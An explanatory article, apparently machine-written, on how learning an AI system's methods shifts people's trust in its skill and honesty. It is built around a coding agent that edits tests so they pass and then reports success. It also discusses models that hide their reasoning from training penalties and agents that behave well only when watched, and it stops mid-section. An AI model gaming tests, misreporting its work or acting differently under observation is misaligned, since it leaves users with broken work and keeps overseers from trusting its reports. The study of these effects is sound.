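# How Discovering an AI System's Methods Affects Trust in Its Competence and Integrity

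## What trust in an AI system consists of, and what learning its methods can change

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it, and to risk some loss, because they expect it to act well. People mostly form that expectation from results, such as a correct answer, a readable translation or a program that runs. They usually learn how the system got the result later, if at all. They may find that it reasoned soundly, took a shortcut, flattered the user, pursued a hidden goal or broke a rule. Such a discovery can affect their judgement of the system's competence, which is the skill it appears to have for the task, and of its integrity, which is its honesty and its adherence to principles they accept.

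Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to fix a program so that it passes a set of automated tests the user provides. The agent correctly reports that every test passes. A week later, the user opens the test files and finds that the agent edited them so that they pass no matter what the program does.

Cases like this are common enough to have a name, reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task's author intended. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models trying, often successfully, to raise their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code". *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *The State of Reward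 Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports similar conduct outside evaluations, in ordinary users' coding sessions, and finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models do it more often.

### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a person's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person expects that party to do something that matters to them, and is willing to depend on this whether or not they can monitor or control what the party does. Vulnerability means having something to lose. A user who deploys an agent's code without reading it may lose data, money or customers if the code fails.

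Predictability alone is not enough for trust on this definition. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always "shoots the messenger". People can predict his reaction, so they don't risk bringing him bad news. An agent that edits the tests whenever it gets stuck is predictable in much the same way.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, navigation systems and industrial controllers, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In its model, beliefs about a system produce the attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues put trust a step later, at the willingness to act, but on either account trust and reliance can occur separately. An operator may trust a controller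 and have no time to switch it on. The user with the edited tests may stop trusting the agent but keep using it because the deadline is close and the test files are now locked. In experiments, questionnaires measure trust and the share of a system's suggestions that people accept measures reliance, so a change in one need not appear in the other.

A fall in trust can also be appropriate. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Their example of too much trust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of too little is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and went without their benefits. They add that trust can be more or less specific, so the user in the coding case might reasonably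 keep trusting the agent to explain code but stop trusting it wherever it can edit the measure of its own success.

### Three grounds of trust, and three kinds of information

Mayer and colleagues argued that a truster looks for three qualities in the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having skills that give the party influence in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the party seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the party follows principles the truster finds acceptable.

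Integrity requires both that someone follow a set of principles and that the person judging them find those principles acceptable. Someone who puts profit above all else may follow that principle consistently, but still lacks integrity to anyone who rejects it. The same is true of an agent that puts a passing score above all else. Mayer and colleagues also list the evidence people use to judge integrity: the consistency of past actions, credible reports from third parties, a sense of justice, and the match between words and deeds. The agent's announcement that all tests had passed was literally true, but it still fails the last of these criteria, the match between words and deeds.

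Mayer and colleagues say the three qualities can vary independently, meaning that they are separable, not that they are unrelated. Their argument rests on examples, such as a would-be mentor who has stellar abilities and known integrity but feels no attachment to the junior colleague. Their model concerns two people in an organisation, so it needs some adapting before it fits a machine.

Lee and See provided one. They sorted what a person can know about automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance information describes what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. Process information describes how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose information describes why somebody developed it, and whether people are using it as its designers intended. Lee and See matched these kinds of information to ability, integrity and benevolence respectively.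 Applied to the coding agent, their scheme looks like this:

| Ground of trust | Kind of information | What the user assumed | What the user can infer from the edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | The agent repaired the program | The passing tests are no evidence that the program works |
| Integrity | Process | The agent worked on the program and left the tests alone | The agent changed the measure and then reported success |
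| Benevolence | Purpose | The agent serves the user's aim of working code | Something in its development favoured passing tests over working code |

Learning a system's method therefore supplies process information, from which people usually draw further conclusions. Lee and See point out that people infer a sound process from good performance and the designer's intent from the internal mechanism. The user had made the first inference without noticing, and the open test file refutes it. Lee and See expected trust to suffer when inference conflicts with observation, as it does here, or when stated intentions conflict with actual conduct. The next section turns to theory to explain why judgements of skill and honesty may then move in different directions.

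Lee and See's scheme fits modern AI less well at the level of purpose, because they had in mind automation that somebody designed for a stated end. As Rogero explains, machine learning reinforces whatever scores well on a measure, and the measure is usually a proxy for what people want, as passing tests are a proxy for working code. A trained system can therefore pursue something that nobody at the company intended. If a system edits a test, that is fairly good evidence of what the training rewarded but much weaker evidence of what the developer wanted, and a user may easily confuse the two.

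### Measuring the two judgements

Much of the experimental work on robots and chatbots uses the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire by the psychologists Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) sets out a version in which respondents rate an agent on 16 words or phrases, from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"). Eight items measure performance trust, which this version calls "capacity trust", and include "reliable", "consistent", "skilled" and "competent". The other eight measure moral trust and include "principled", "has integrity", "sincere" and "candid". Researchers average the ratings in each set to get its score. Respondents who find a word absurd for the agent can tick "Does Not Fit", and researchers then treat that item as missing.

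Malle and Ullman based the questionnaire's items on how ordinary people understand trust-related words, as they describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They asked participants to place each of 62 terms between trust in an agent's capacity and personal trust, and found four clusters where they had expected two. For a second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups of their own making. A fifth cluster appeared, benevolence, with items such as "kind" and "has goodwill", and the questionnaire grew to 20 items. The moral half of this version combines integrity and benevolence, so a drop in moral trust could mean that people think the system is dishonest or that they think it does not care about them. Readers can tell which only if the researchers report the subscales separately. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and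 Promotes Dependence* (2025), an experiment on flattering chatbots, used a shortened form of the second version, with "has integrity" and "has goodwill" among its six moral items. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) instead uses separate statements for integrity ("This AI assistant is honest"), benevolence ("This AI assistant has my best interests in mind") and expertise.

In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle tested whether people judge competence and integrity separately or make one judgement and apply it to every item. In the online study, 759 adults each read about a robot in a responsible job, rated it, read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. A security robot that picked airport travellers for pat-downs might go from completing its task 7 times out of 10 to only 4, or begin to disregard the airport's procedures. Ratings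 of "reliable" and "capable" moved together, and so did ratings of "ethical" and "sincere", which suggests separate judgements. Ullman and Malle acknowledge that this evidence is partial, because the two groups of ratings also responded rather similarly, though "reliable" and "capable" were more sensitive to the changes.

In some versions of that study's story, the robot began to give the reason for its choices, or failed to give the real one, and this barely changed any of the ratings. A single clause in the story conveyed the whole change, which may explain the small effect, so the result is weak evidence that people do not mind concealment. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) makes the broader objection that a questionnaire validated on written descriptions may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot.

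Malle and Ullman report that the subscales tend to correlate highly, often above 0.5. In a later study by Ullman, though, information about a particular quality, such as kindness, changed scores on the matching subscale most. If competence and integrity scores both fall after people discover a system's methods, a general dislike of the system would explain the result about as well as two separate judgements would. General dislike would less easily explain scores that move in opposite directions.

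To compare the size of effects across studies, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose that people who know about the edited tests rate the agent 3.9 on average for moral trust, people who do not know rate it 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.6. The difference is 0.8 points, so d is 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). Even a medium effect leaves much overlap between the groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of those who know would still rate the agent above the average of those who do not.

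### What people discover, and how they find out

Studies differ in which kind of method participants learn about. It may be the system's reasoning, meaning the steps that led to an answer, or a decision rule, such as the weight a lending system gives to income. It may be a shortcut, like the edited tests, which produces a result that looks right without the work behind it. It may be an influence tactic, such as flattery, which acts on the user and so affects benevolence more directly than a decision rule does. Or it may be a hidden goal, which the system pursues without the user's knowledge. A participant who reads a tidy chain of reasoning and one who learns that a chatbot was steering her have both discovered a method, but there is little reason to expect the same effect on trust.

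A method can also come to light in different ways: the system may tell the user, an interface may display the reasoning or the rule, or an outsider may find out. In the coding case, the agent would have shown candour by confessing, whereas a user who stumbles on the edit also learns that the agent kept quiet about it. Outsiders have tools that most users lack. Gabor and colleagues, for example, combined extra tests that the agent never saw, AI models acting as judges, and automatic detection of changes to test files. What a system or an interface shows may also be wrong. Rogero notes that when developers penalise a model in training for suspicious reasoning, it may learn to obscure the reasoning and continue the exploit.

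Learning an AI system's methods differs from learning that a person used AI. When a programmer admits that an agent wrote the code she handed in, her colleagues revise their opinion of her skill, her effort, and her honesty about whose work it was, but they may think no worse of the agent. Studies of such disclosures measure trust in the human user, and their results do not apply to trust in the system.

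### The dispute over trusting machines

Several philosophers would object to speaking of trust in an AI system at all. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance by the fact that trust can be betrayed. Neighbours who set their clocks by Kant's daily walk would be disappointed if he overslept, but not betrayed. Karen Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), tied trust to optimism about the other's goodwill and competence, and Katherine Hawley, in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), tied it to the belief that the other has a commitment and will meet it. If a machine has neither goodwill nor commitments, people can only rely on it. Mark Ryan drew that conclusion for AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), adding that nobody can hold an AI system responsible for what it does. On this view, the user whose agent edited the tests has a defective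 tool and perhaps a complaint against its supplier, but no grounds for feeling betrayed by the agent.

Many people nevertheless judge machines in moral terms. The definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues allows for this, since it requires only that the trusting person *perceive* the other party as acting with volition. Respondents choose "Does Not Fit" more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items, which suggests that they rate a machine on a term only when the term makes sense to them. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) surveyed Africans about what trust meant to them, without mentioning AI. Some answers confined trust to people, others extended it to "human or machine", and many mixed terms such as reliability with honesty, integrity and respect. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which covers military uses, acknowledges that people care more about performance with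 machines, but argues that there is sometimes good reason to weigh a machine's moral characteristics.

The two camps may be talking about different things. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a property a system has and for an observer's perception of it. Ryan's argument is about what machines can be, while the questionnaires record how people perceive them. A person may well perceive integrity in a system that has none.

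A third position accepts the moral judgement but applies it to those behind the system. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that talk of trustworthy artefacts can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions that produce them, and that trust in AI is better understood as trust in the relationships it mediates. If a design encourages deception, its designers have broken the norms of honesty and respect. A respondent who gives the coding agent a 1 for "has integrity" may be judging the company that released it. The score alone does not show whether the respondent means the agent or the company, and the difference matters because a user who blames the company has a reason to doubt its other products as well.

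## Theory: why one discovery can raise trust in skill and lower trust in honesty

A user who finds that a coding agent edited its tests may think slightly better of its skill, since an inept agent might not have known which file to change, but will probably think much less of its honesty. Psychologists found a reason for this difference by studying how people judge one another. People without ability rarely succeed at hard tasks, so one success is strong evidence of ability, and honest people rarely cheat, so one dishonest act is strong evidence of dishonesty.

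### The asymmetry between skill and honesty

Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed the explanation in 1979. In their model, as *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) summarises it, people assume that being at one end of a trait's scale limits how a person can behave, while being at the other end does not. A strong chess player can play brilliantly or poorly, depending on how hard she tries, but a beginner can only play poorly. A brilliant game therefore shows that the player is strong, but people discount a poor game because either player could have produced it.

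People reason about honesty in the opposite way. They assume that an honest person will not cheat in any situation, whereas a dishonest person may cheat or behave well, depending on the incentives and the chance of getting caught. One honest act is therefore weak evidence of honesty. In Kim and colleagues' examples, a batter who hits one home run is still seen as a home run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards, while an employee who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler after years without another theft. They used this asymmetry to predict when an apology works better than a denial for someone accused of wrongdoing, which a later section covers.

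John Skowronski and Donal Carlston gave a more general account in 1987, arguing that people weigh behaviour by how diagnostic it is, meaning how much likelier it is under one hypothesis about a person than under the rival. Bad acts weigh more in judgements of morality, and good performances weigh more in judgements of ability, because they are more diagnostic. This account doesn't require firm limits on what anyone can do. Cheating can be diagnostic even if honest people occasionally cheat, provided that dishonest people do it far more often.

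*The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* summarises research in which learning about a person's morality changed overall impressions more than learning about their competence or sociability. If the same is true of machines, a user who decides that an agent is slightly more skilled but much less honest than they had thought will probably think worse of it overall.

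The asymmetry has limits even when people judge other people. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports four studies of moderate traits and moderate behaviour, with Italian and American participants. Participants thought a moral person was more likely to act immorally now and then than an immoral person was to act morally, which is the reverse of what Reeder and Brewer's model implies. People apparently expect small lapses from decent people. Users might likewise excuse an agent that describes 94 passing tests out of 100 as "nearly all". How readily they would excuse an agent that rewrites the tests depends on how serious they think that is.

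### The edited tests in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how large the asymmetry can be. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how diagnostic the evidence is. The further the ratio is above or below 1, the more the evidence changes the belief.

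The numbers here are illustrative. Before the discovery, the user thinks the agent is 90% likely to be honest and 70% likely to be capable of repairing programs like this one. They expect an honest agent to edit the tests in 1% of runs and a dishonest one in 30%. They expect a capable agent to do so in 20% of runs and an incapable one in 15%. The last two figures are close because a capable agent is better at finding and changing the right file but has less need to.

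| Judgement | Probability before | Chance of the edit if true | Chance of the edit if false | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is honest | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| The agent is capable | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

For honesty, the old odds are 9 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1/30, so the new odds are 0.3 to 1 and the probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.23. For capability, the old odds are 7 to 3 and the likelihood ratio is 4/3, so the same discovery raises the odds to about 3.1 to 1 and the probability from 0.7 to about 0.76.

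The high starting figure for honesty has some support. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people trusted strangers to a surprising degree, because they assume trust is warranted until they have evidence against it. A more suspicious user who began at 0.50 would end at about 0.03.

Ordinary evidence shows the same pattern. With the same figures, a single run in which the agent leaves the tests alone raises the probability that it is honest only from 0.90 to 0.93. A single difficult repair is much stronger evidence of skill. If a capable agent manages such a repair in 40 runs out of 100 and an incapable one in 2, one success raises the probability that the agent is capable from 0.70 to 0.98, and one failure lowers it only to 0.59.

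The small rise in perceived skill is the less certain of the example's two results, because it depends on how the user interprets the edit. If the agent had instead exploited an obscure flaw in the scoring software, the user might think that capable agents do this in 5% of runs and incapable ones in 0.5%, and the probability that the agent is capable would rise to 0.96. But a user may also take the edit as a sign that the agent could not repair the program and gave up. If they think that capable agents edit tests in 10% of runs and incapable ones in 30%, that probability falls to about 0.44. Skill at exploiting a measure is therefore separate from skill at the task itself, and a questionnaire item such as "skilled" leaves unclear which one respondents should rate.

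Bayes' rule gives the conclusion a consistent observer would draw from these assumptions, but real people may draw a different one. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, which covers impressions of both people and non-social things, describes how people do not simply accumulate evidence when they update their impressions. The result also depends on how people interpret new information and fit it to what they already believe. The calculation explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts anyone's rating on a scale.

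### Why good conduct under observation may count for little

After the discovery, the user keeps the agent, and it completes ten more runs without touching the tests. On the figures above, an honest agent produces a clean run 99 times out of 100 and a dishonest one 70 times out of 100. Each clean run therefore multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.41, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 32. This raises the odds from 0.3 to about 9.6, a probability of about 0.91, and restores the user's original belief.

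That result depends on the figure of 0.70, which assumes that a dishonest agent cheats whenever it has an opportunity. But the user is now checking every run, and a dishonest agent might behave well whenever it detects a check. If it produces a clean run 98 times out of 100 under observation, each clean run multiplies the odds of honesty by only 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Ten clean runs would raise the probability of honesty from 0.23 to 0.25, and the user would need about 335 to get back to 0.90.

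| Ten clean runs after the discovery | Chance of a clean run if honest | Chance of a clean run if dishonest | Probability of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves the same whether or not anyone checks | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| A dishonest agent behaves well under observation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

If the user locks the test files so that no agent can change them, honest and dishonest agents will both leave them unchanged in every run. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so no number of clean runs provides any evidence about the agent's honesty. The lock makes it safer to rely on the agent for this task, but it gives no reason to trust the agent on a task without a lock.

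People seem to make a similar allowance when judging other people. Kim and colleagues name sufficient surveillance as one reason people discount an honest act. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014) tested a related idea with money. Participants first chose a generous or a mean way to divide a sum with someone who had no say. Only some knew from the start that this choice might matter later. In a second game, another participant decided whether to trust them. Before that decision, some of the dividers could reveal or conceal their real choice but not misstate it, while others could claim anything. Generosity was most persuasive when the divider had not known it would count and could not lie about it. People were less persuaded when it could have been strategic or a lie, and their caution was sensible, because participants who had been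 mean lied about it when they could and then proved untrustworthy.

Users of a coding agent learn the most about its honesty from runs in which it could have cheated and had no sign that anyone would look. Checks the agent cannot detect, such as the hidden tests Gabor and colleagues used, come closer to that condition than an announced review. The agent's conduct before the discovery may therefore be better evidence than its conduct afterwards, if the user kept records of it.

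### Why the process matters when the outcome is good

Methods can also affect trust when the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose the user learns from the log that the agent studied the scoring code, worked out how to beat it, and then repaired the program properly. The user got what they asked for, but many people would trust this agent less than one that had simply repaired the program.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, offer an explanation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their everyday example is a colleague who, when someone asks her to proofread a paper, first wants to know how many pages it has. She may well agree to do it, but people view her with more suspicion than a colleague who agrees at once. The authors represent this in what they call the envelope game. It has two players, who meet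 repeatedly, and each round goes as follows:

1. An envelope contains the size of Player 1's temptation to defect, meaning what Player 1 would gain by letting Player 2 down. The temptation is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p.
2. Player 1 either opens the envelope and looks, or leaves it closed.
3. Player 1 either cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both choices, either ends the relationship or continues it. If Player 2 continues, another round follows with probability w.

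Cooperation pays a to Player 1 and b to Player 2. Defection pays Player 1 c_low when the temptation is low and a larger amount, c_high, when it is high, and both are more than a. Defection pays Player 2 d, which is a loss. The temptation is low with probability p, which is greater than 1/2. The harm from defection is large enough that pb + (1 − p)d is less than zero, so Player 2 would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

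Hoffman and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one of them, Player 1 cooperates without looking and Player 2 ends the relationship if Player 1 ever looks. It exists when

a / (1 − w) ≥ p × c_low + (1 − p) × c_high

The left side is Player 1's expected payoff from a lasting relationship, since receiving a in each round, with probability w of another round, adds up to a / (1 − w). The right side is the average temptation. In another equilibrium, Player 1 looks but cooperates anyway, and Player 2 ends the relationship only after a defection. This equilibrium requires a / (1 − w) to be at least c_high, the largest temptation, because a player who looks will know when the temptation is that large. When the value of the relationship lies between the average temptation and the largest one, cooperation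 can survive only if Player 1 doesn't look.

Suppose, for illustration, that a and b are 1, d is −4, c_low is 2, c_high is 10, p is 0.75 and w is 0.8. A lasting relationship is then worth 5 to each player, which is more than the average temptation of 4 but less than the largest, 10. If Player 2 leaves only after Player 1 defects, Player 1 does best to look, cooperate while the temptation is low, and defect the first time it is high. On average, this earns Player 1 about 8.1 and loses Player 2 about 0.6. If Player 2 instead leaves as soon as Player 1 looks, Player 1 earns at most 4 on average by looking and 5 by cooperating without looking, so Player 1 does better not to look.

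Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that Player 1 will look, Player 2 does better to pay attention to it, although looking does Player 2 no harm in itself. The players don't have to reason this out. In the simulations, successful strategies spread through two populations over 1,000 generations, from random starting mixtures. Cooperation without looking emerged in some cases. In others, Player 1 always defected, or some players looked and cooperated anyway. A gut feeling that calculating partners are unsafe could spread in the same way, through learning or evolution. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) develops a version for a game that the players do not repeat, which is closer to the position of someone who uses an unfamiliar system once.

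Under the model, people should not mind a calculating partner in two cases. In the first, even the largest temptation is smaller than the value of the relationship, as with a business partner who would lose more by cheating than he could gain. In the second, defections do little harm. If d were −1 in the example above, Player 2 would gain on average even from a partner who sometimes defects. By this reasoning, a user has little cause to worry about a calculating agent that renames files, but much more if it has access to customer accounts.

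What the partner is calculating also matters. Hoffman and colleagues observe that people want a politician to think hard about how many lives a war would cost, but distrust one who thinks about how the war would affect his re-election. People object to a partner weighing his own costs and benefits. In the coding case, an agent is calculating on the user's behalf when it works out what would happen to the user's data if a repair failed, but not when it works out whether the user will read the test files. A later section covers a related reaction, distrust of agents that calculate moral trade-offs.

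### Experiments on uncalculating cooperation

The game predicts that people will avoid looking when others can see them, and that observers will trust those who don't look. Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested both predictions in two experiments with economic games. The first measured whether participants chose to check the exact cost of cooperating before they decided, and the second measured how long they spent considering the cost. Participants whose decision process was visible to others checked the cost less often and decided to cooperate more quickly. Those who cooperated without calculating also proved more trustworthy later than those who calculated before cooperating.

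In an online atlas of replications, FORRT lists one attempt, from 2024, to replicate *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, and records it as failed. The attempt tested only one of the paper's results, so it does not refute everything Jordan and colleagues reported, but it does lower confidence in their findings.

In online experiments reported in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024), one participant decided whether to help someone, or to punish a cheat, and could first check what this would cost. A second participant then decided how much money to entrust to the first, so trust was measured by behaviour and not only by ratings. As in the earlier work, not checking the cost of helping signalled trustworthiness, but the evidence that observers trusted uncalculating helpers more was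 mixed. When the decision was whether to punish, not checking the cost was associated with greater trustworthiness only among those who chose not to punish.

Engeler and Raihani also let participants check how their decision would affect the other person, which comes closer to testing the distinction between calculating for oneself and calculating for others. The results were mixed for helping and inconclusive for punishment. The envelope game offers a coherent reason why people might distrust a calculating partner, but the experiments only modestly support the claim that they consistently do. All of these experiments had people judge other people, with small sums at stake.

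### How far the theory applies to machines

The asymmetry between skill and honesty depends on character being stable. People are still wary of an embezzler years later because they assume his character hasn't changed. A program may have no stable character. An agent may leave the tests alone under one set of instructions and edit them under another, and the user may not know which difference in the wording matters. One edit is then good evidence about how that agent behaves in that situation, and the ten clean runs count only as far as they came from similar situations. But machine misconduct is more informative than a person's in one respect, because many users may run copies of the same trained model. An edit that one user discovers is evidence about all of those copies, while an embezzler's record is evidence about only one employee.

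Judgements of competence may also differ for AI systems. People forgive a skilled person's poor performance because skilled people have bad days. Someone who believes that a program does the same thing every time can't explain a failure that way, and may treat a single failure as typical. For that user, failure would be stronger evidence of low skill than Reeder and Brewer's model implies, and the asymmetry in judgements of skill would shrink or disappear.

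Updates complicate this further, because a developer can replace the system while keeping its name. Suppose a new version of the agent arrives the day after the discovery, and the user thinks there is an even chance that the developer trained away the tendency to edit tests. The user would return to the original 0.90 if the tendency is gone and stay at 0.23 if it remains, so their new belief is the average, about 0.57, even though they have not yet seen the new version do anything. For the same reason, a long clean record is weaker evidence about a new version than about the version that earned it, and how much weaker depends on how similarly the developer trained the two.

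Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that an AI system may cheat without being dishonest. If the user's instruction was "make all the tests pass", an agent that edited the tests followed it literally. Training on a proxy measure can also give an agent a badly specified goal. An observer who accepts this should raise their estimate of how often an otherwise honest agent would edit the tests. If that estimate is 10 runs in 100 instead of 1, the likelihood ratio is 1/3, and the probability that the agent is honest falls from 0.90 to 0.75 instead of to 0.23. Two users can see the same edited file and disagree about the agent's honesty because they disagree about how clear the instructions were.

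Observers may not accept that excuse. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models observers who judge people's trustworthiness by their cooperation, in circumstances that may or may not excuse a failure to cooperate. Observers can follow a flexible rule that makes allowances or a rigid one that makes none. When the model is extended to loyalty, they may demand displays of loyalty that require sacrifice, even from people who claim a legitimate excuse. A user who cannot inspect how a developer trained an agent is in a similar position, since careless and careful developers alike can say "the goal was badly specified". The user may reasonably refuse to rely on the agent without deciding whether the excuse is true.

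The envelope game needs more adjustment than the Bayesian example to fit AI systems. It assumes that Player 1 cannot look while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this holds for people because they tend to reveal that they have looked, for instance by how long they take to answer or what questions they ask. A program's response time may reflect the length of the computation and the load on the servers, so a slow answer is poor evidence of temptation. Its written reasoning can reveal much more than a human pause, but only if it is a faithful record. Reading the test files is also an ordinary part of programming, so the user would have to distinguish an agent that reads them to understand the task from one that reads them to find a way around it.

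The game also assumes that Player 1 loses something when the relationship ends. When users abandon a coding agent, the company loses their fees. The company fits the role of Player 1 better than the agent does, because it profits from lasting relationships and is sometimes tempted to put its own gains ahead of its users' interests, for example by training a system for high scores that help to sell it. If users leave companies whose systems look for ways to cheat, those companies have a reason to train the habit out. They have much less reason if users cannot see the habit, or if training the system to hide it costs less than training it out.

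Because of these difficulties, it may be better to ask whether a system's goals fit the user's interests than whether it has a good character. Arianna Manzini and colleagues take roughly this approach in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024). On their account, trust in an assistant is justified when it is competent and aligned, where "aligned" means that its conduct fits the interests and values it ought to serve. They also ask whether trust in the developers is justified, since users have to trust them too. Alignment covers much of what integrity and benevolence cover in judgements of people, but it does not require the machine to have principles or goodwill.

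Manzini and colleagues describe when people *ought* to trust a system, which is separate from how people feel after a discovery. Their standard gives a fairly clear answer about the coding agent, whether or not it was dishonest. If the agent edits tests because its goal was badly specified, it fails on alignment and will keep failing until somebody corrects the goal. A user who doesn't think the agent was dishonest therefore still has good reason to read the test files.

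## Experiments that show people an AI system's reasoning

The user in the coding example discovered a broken rule, but most people who look into how an AI system works find something more ordinary, such as a list of the factors it weighed or the steps leading to an answer. Experiments on this kind of disclosure test whether seeing a system's reasoning makes people trust it more, and whether it helps them tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. An explanation can increase trust without helping people tell which answers are right.

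Two experiments from 2016 show why disclosure looked promising and why its effects are hard to predict. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students said they would trust it. After the researchers showed them which parts of each photograph had determined the prediction, the number who trusted the classifier fell to 3, and the number who named snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25.

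René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* studied an online course in which students graded one another's work and an algorithm computed the final grade. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Giving them still more detail reduced their trust again. The explanation made no difference among students whose grade met their expectations, perhaps because they had no reason to wonder about the method.

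In both experiments, the researchers supplied the explanation, whereas a modern language model writes out its own reasoning in fluent prose. Readers may find that reasoning convincing for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

### Agreement with the AI when its reasoning is on display

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and judge invented candidates, with advice from an AI system. A formula generated the right answers from 1-to-5 ratings of education (weighted 1), experience (1.2) and personality fit (1.5). Participants learned the pattern from 10 past decisions, and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked from the same 10.

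In each round, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Each correct decision earned them $0.075. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The brief-reasoning group also read one line of argument that led to it, and the extensive-reasoning group read three. For the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI had information about the candidates' personality fit. For the last 20, participants had this information, and the researchers told them that the AI did not.

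| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI, first 20 rounds | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final agreement with the AI, last 20 rounds | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement, in points | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Gain in accuracy, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In the first 20 rounds, the extra agreement slightly improved participants' results because the researchers had set up the task so that the AI was more accurate than people who could not see personality fit. Agreement rose by only two percentage points, or less than half a decision per person over the 20 rounds, and the rise for brief reasoning narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

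In the last 20 rounds, participants' trust was poorly calibrated in Lee and See's sense, meaning that it did not match what the AI could do. Participants now had each candidate's rating for personality fit, the most heavily weighted of the three, and they knew that the AI did not have it. For example, a candidate might have a 4 for education, a 4 for experience and a 1 for personality fit. On education and experience alone, this candidate scores 8.8, well above the 6.6 of someone with a 3 on both, so the AI will probably recommend hiring. With personality fit included, the candidate scores 10.3, below the 11.1 of someone with a 3 on everything, so a participant has good reason to overrule the AI. The AI's reasoning covers only education and experience, so it gives no reason to disregard the low personality fit. Yet participants who read the reasoning followed the AI's recommendations more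 often than those who had not.

Participants in every group made some allowance for what the AI lacked. They agreed with it less and became more accurate, but both changes were smaller when they could read its reasoning. The difference in agreement was a little under one decision in 20. The gain in accuracy may have been smaller partly because the displayed reasoning had already made participants slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds.

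Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they were not simply letting it think for them. The brief and extensive versions of the reasoning persuaded them almost equally. Chen and colleagues caution that experts might respond differently, because they might be surer of their own knowledge or more easily impressed by reasoning in the jargon of their field.

### What people miss in flawed reasoning

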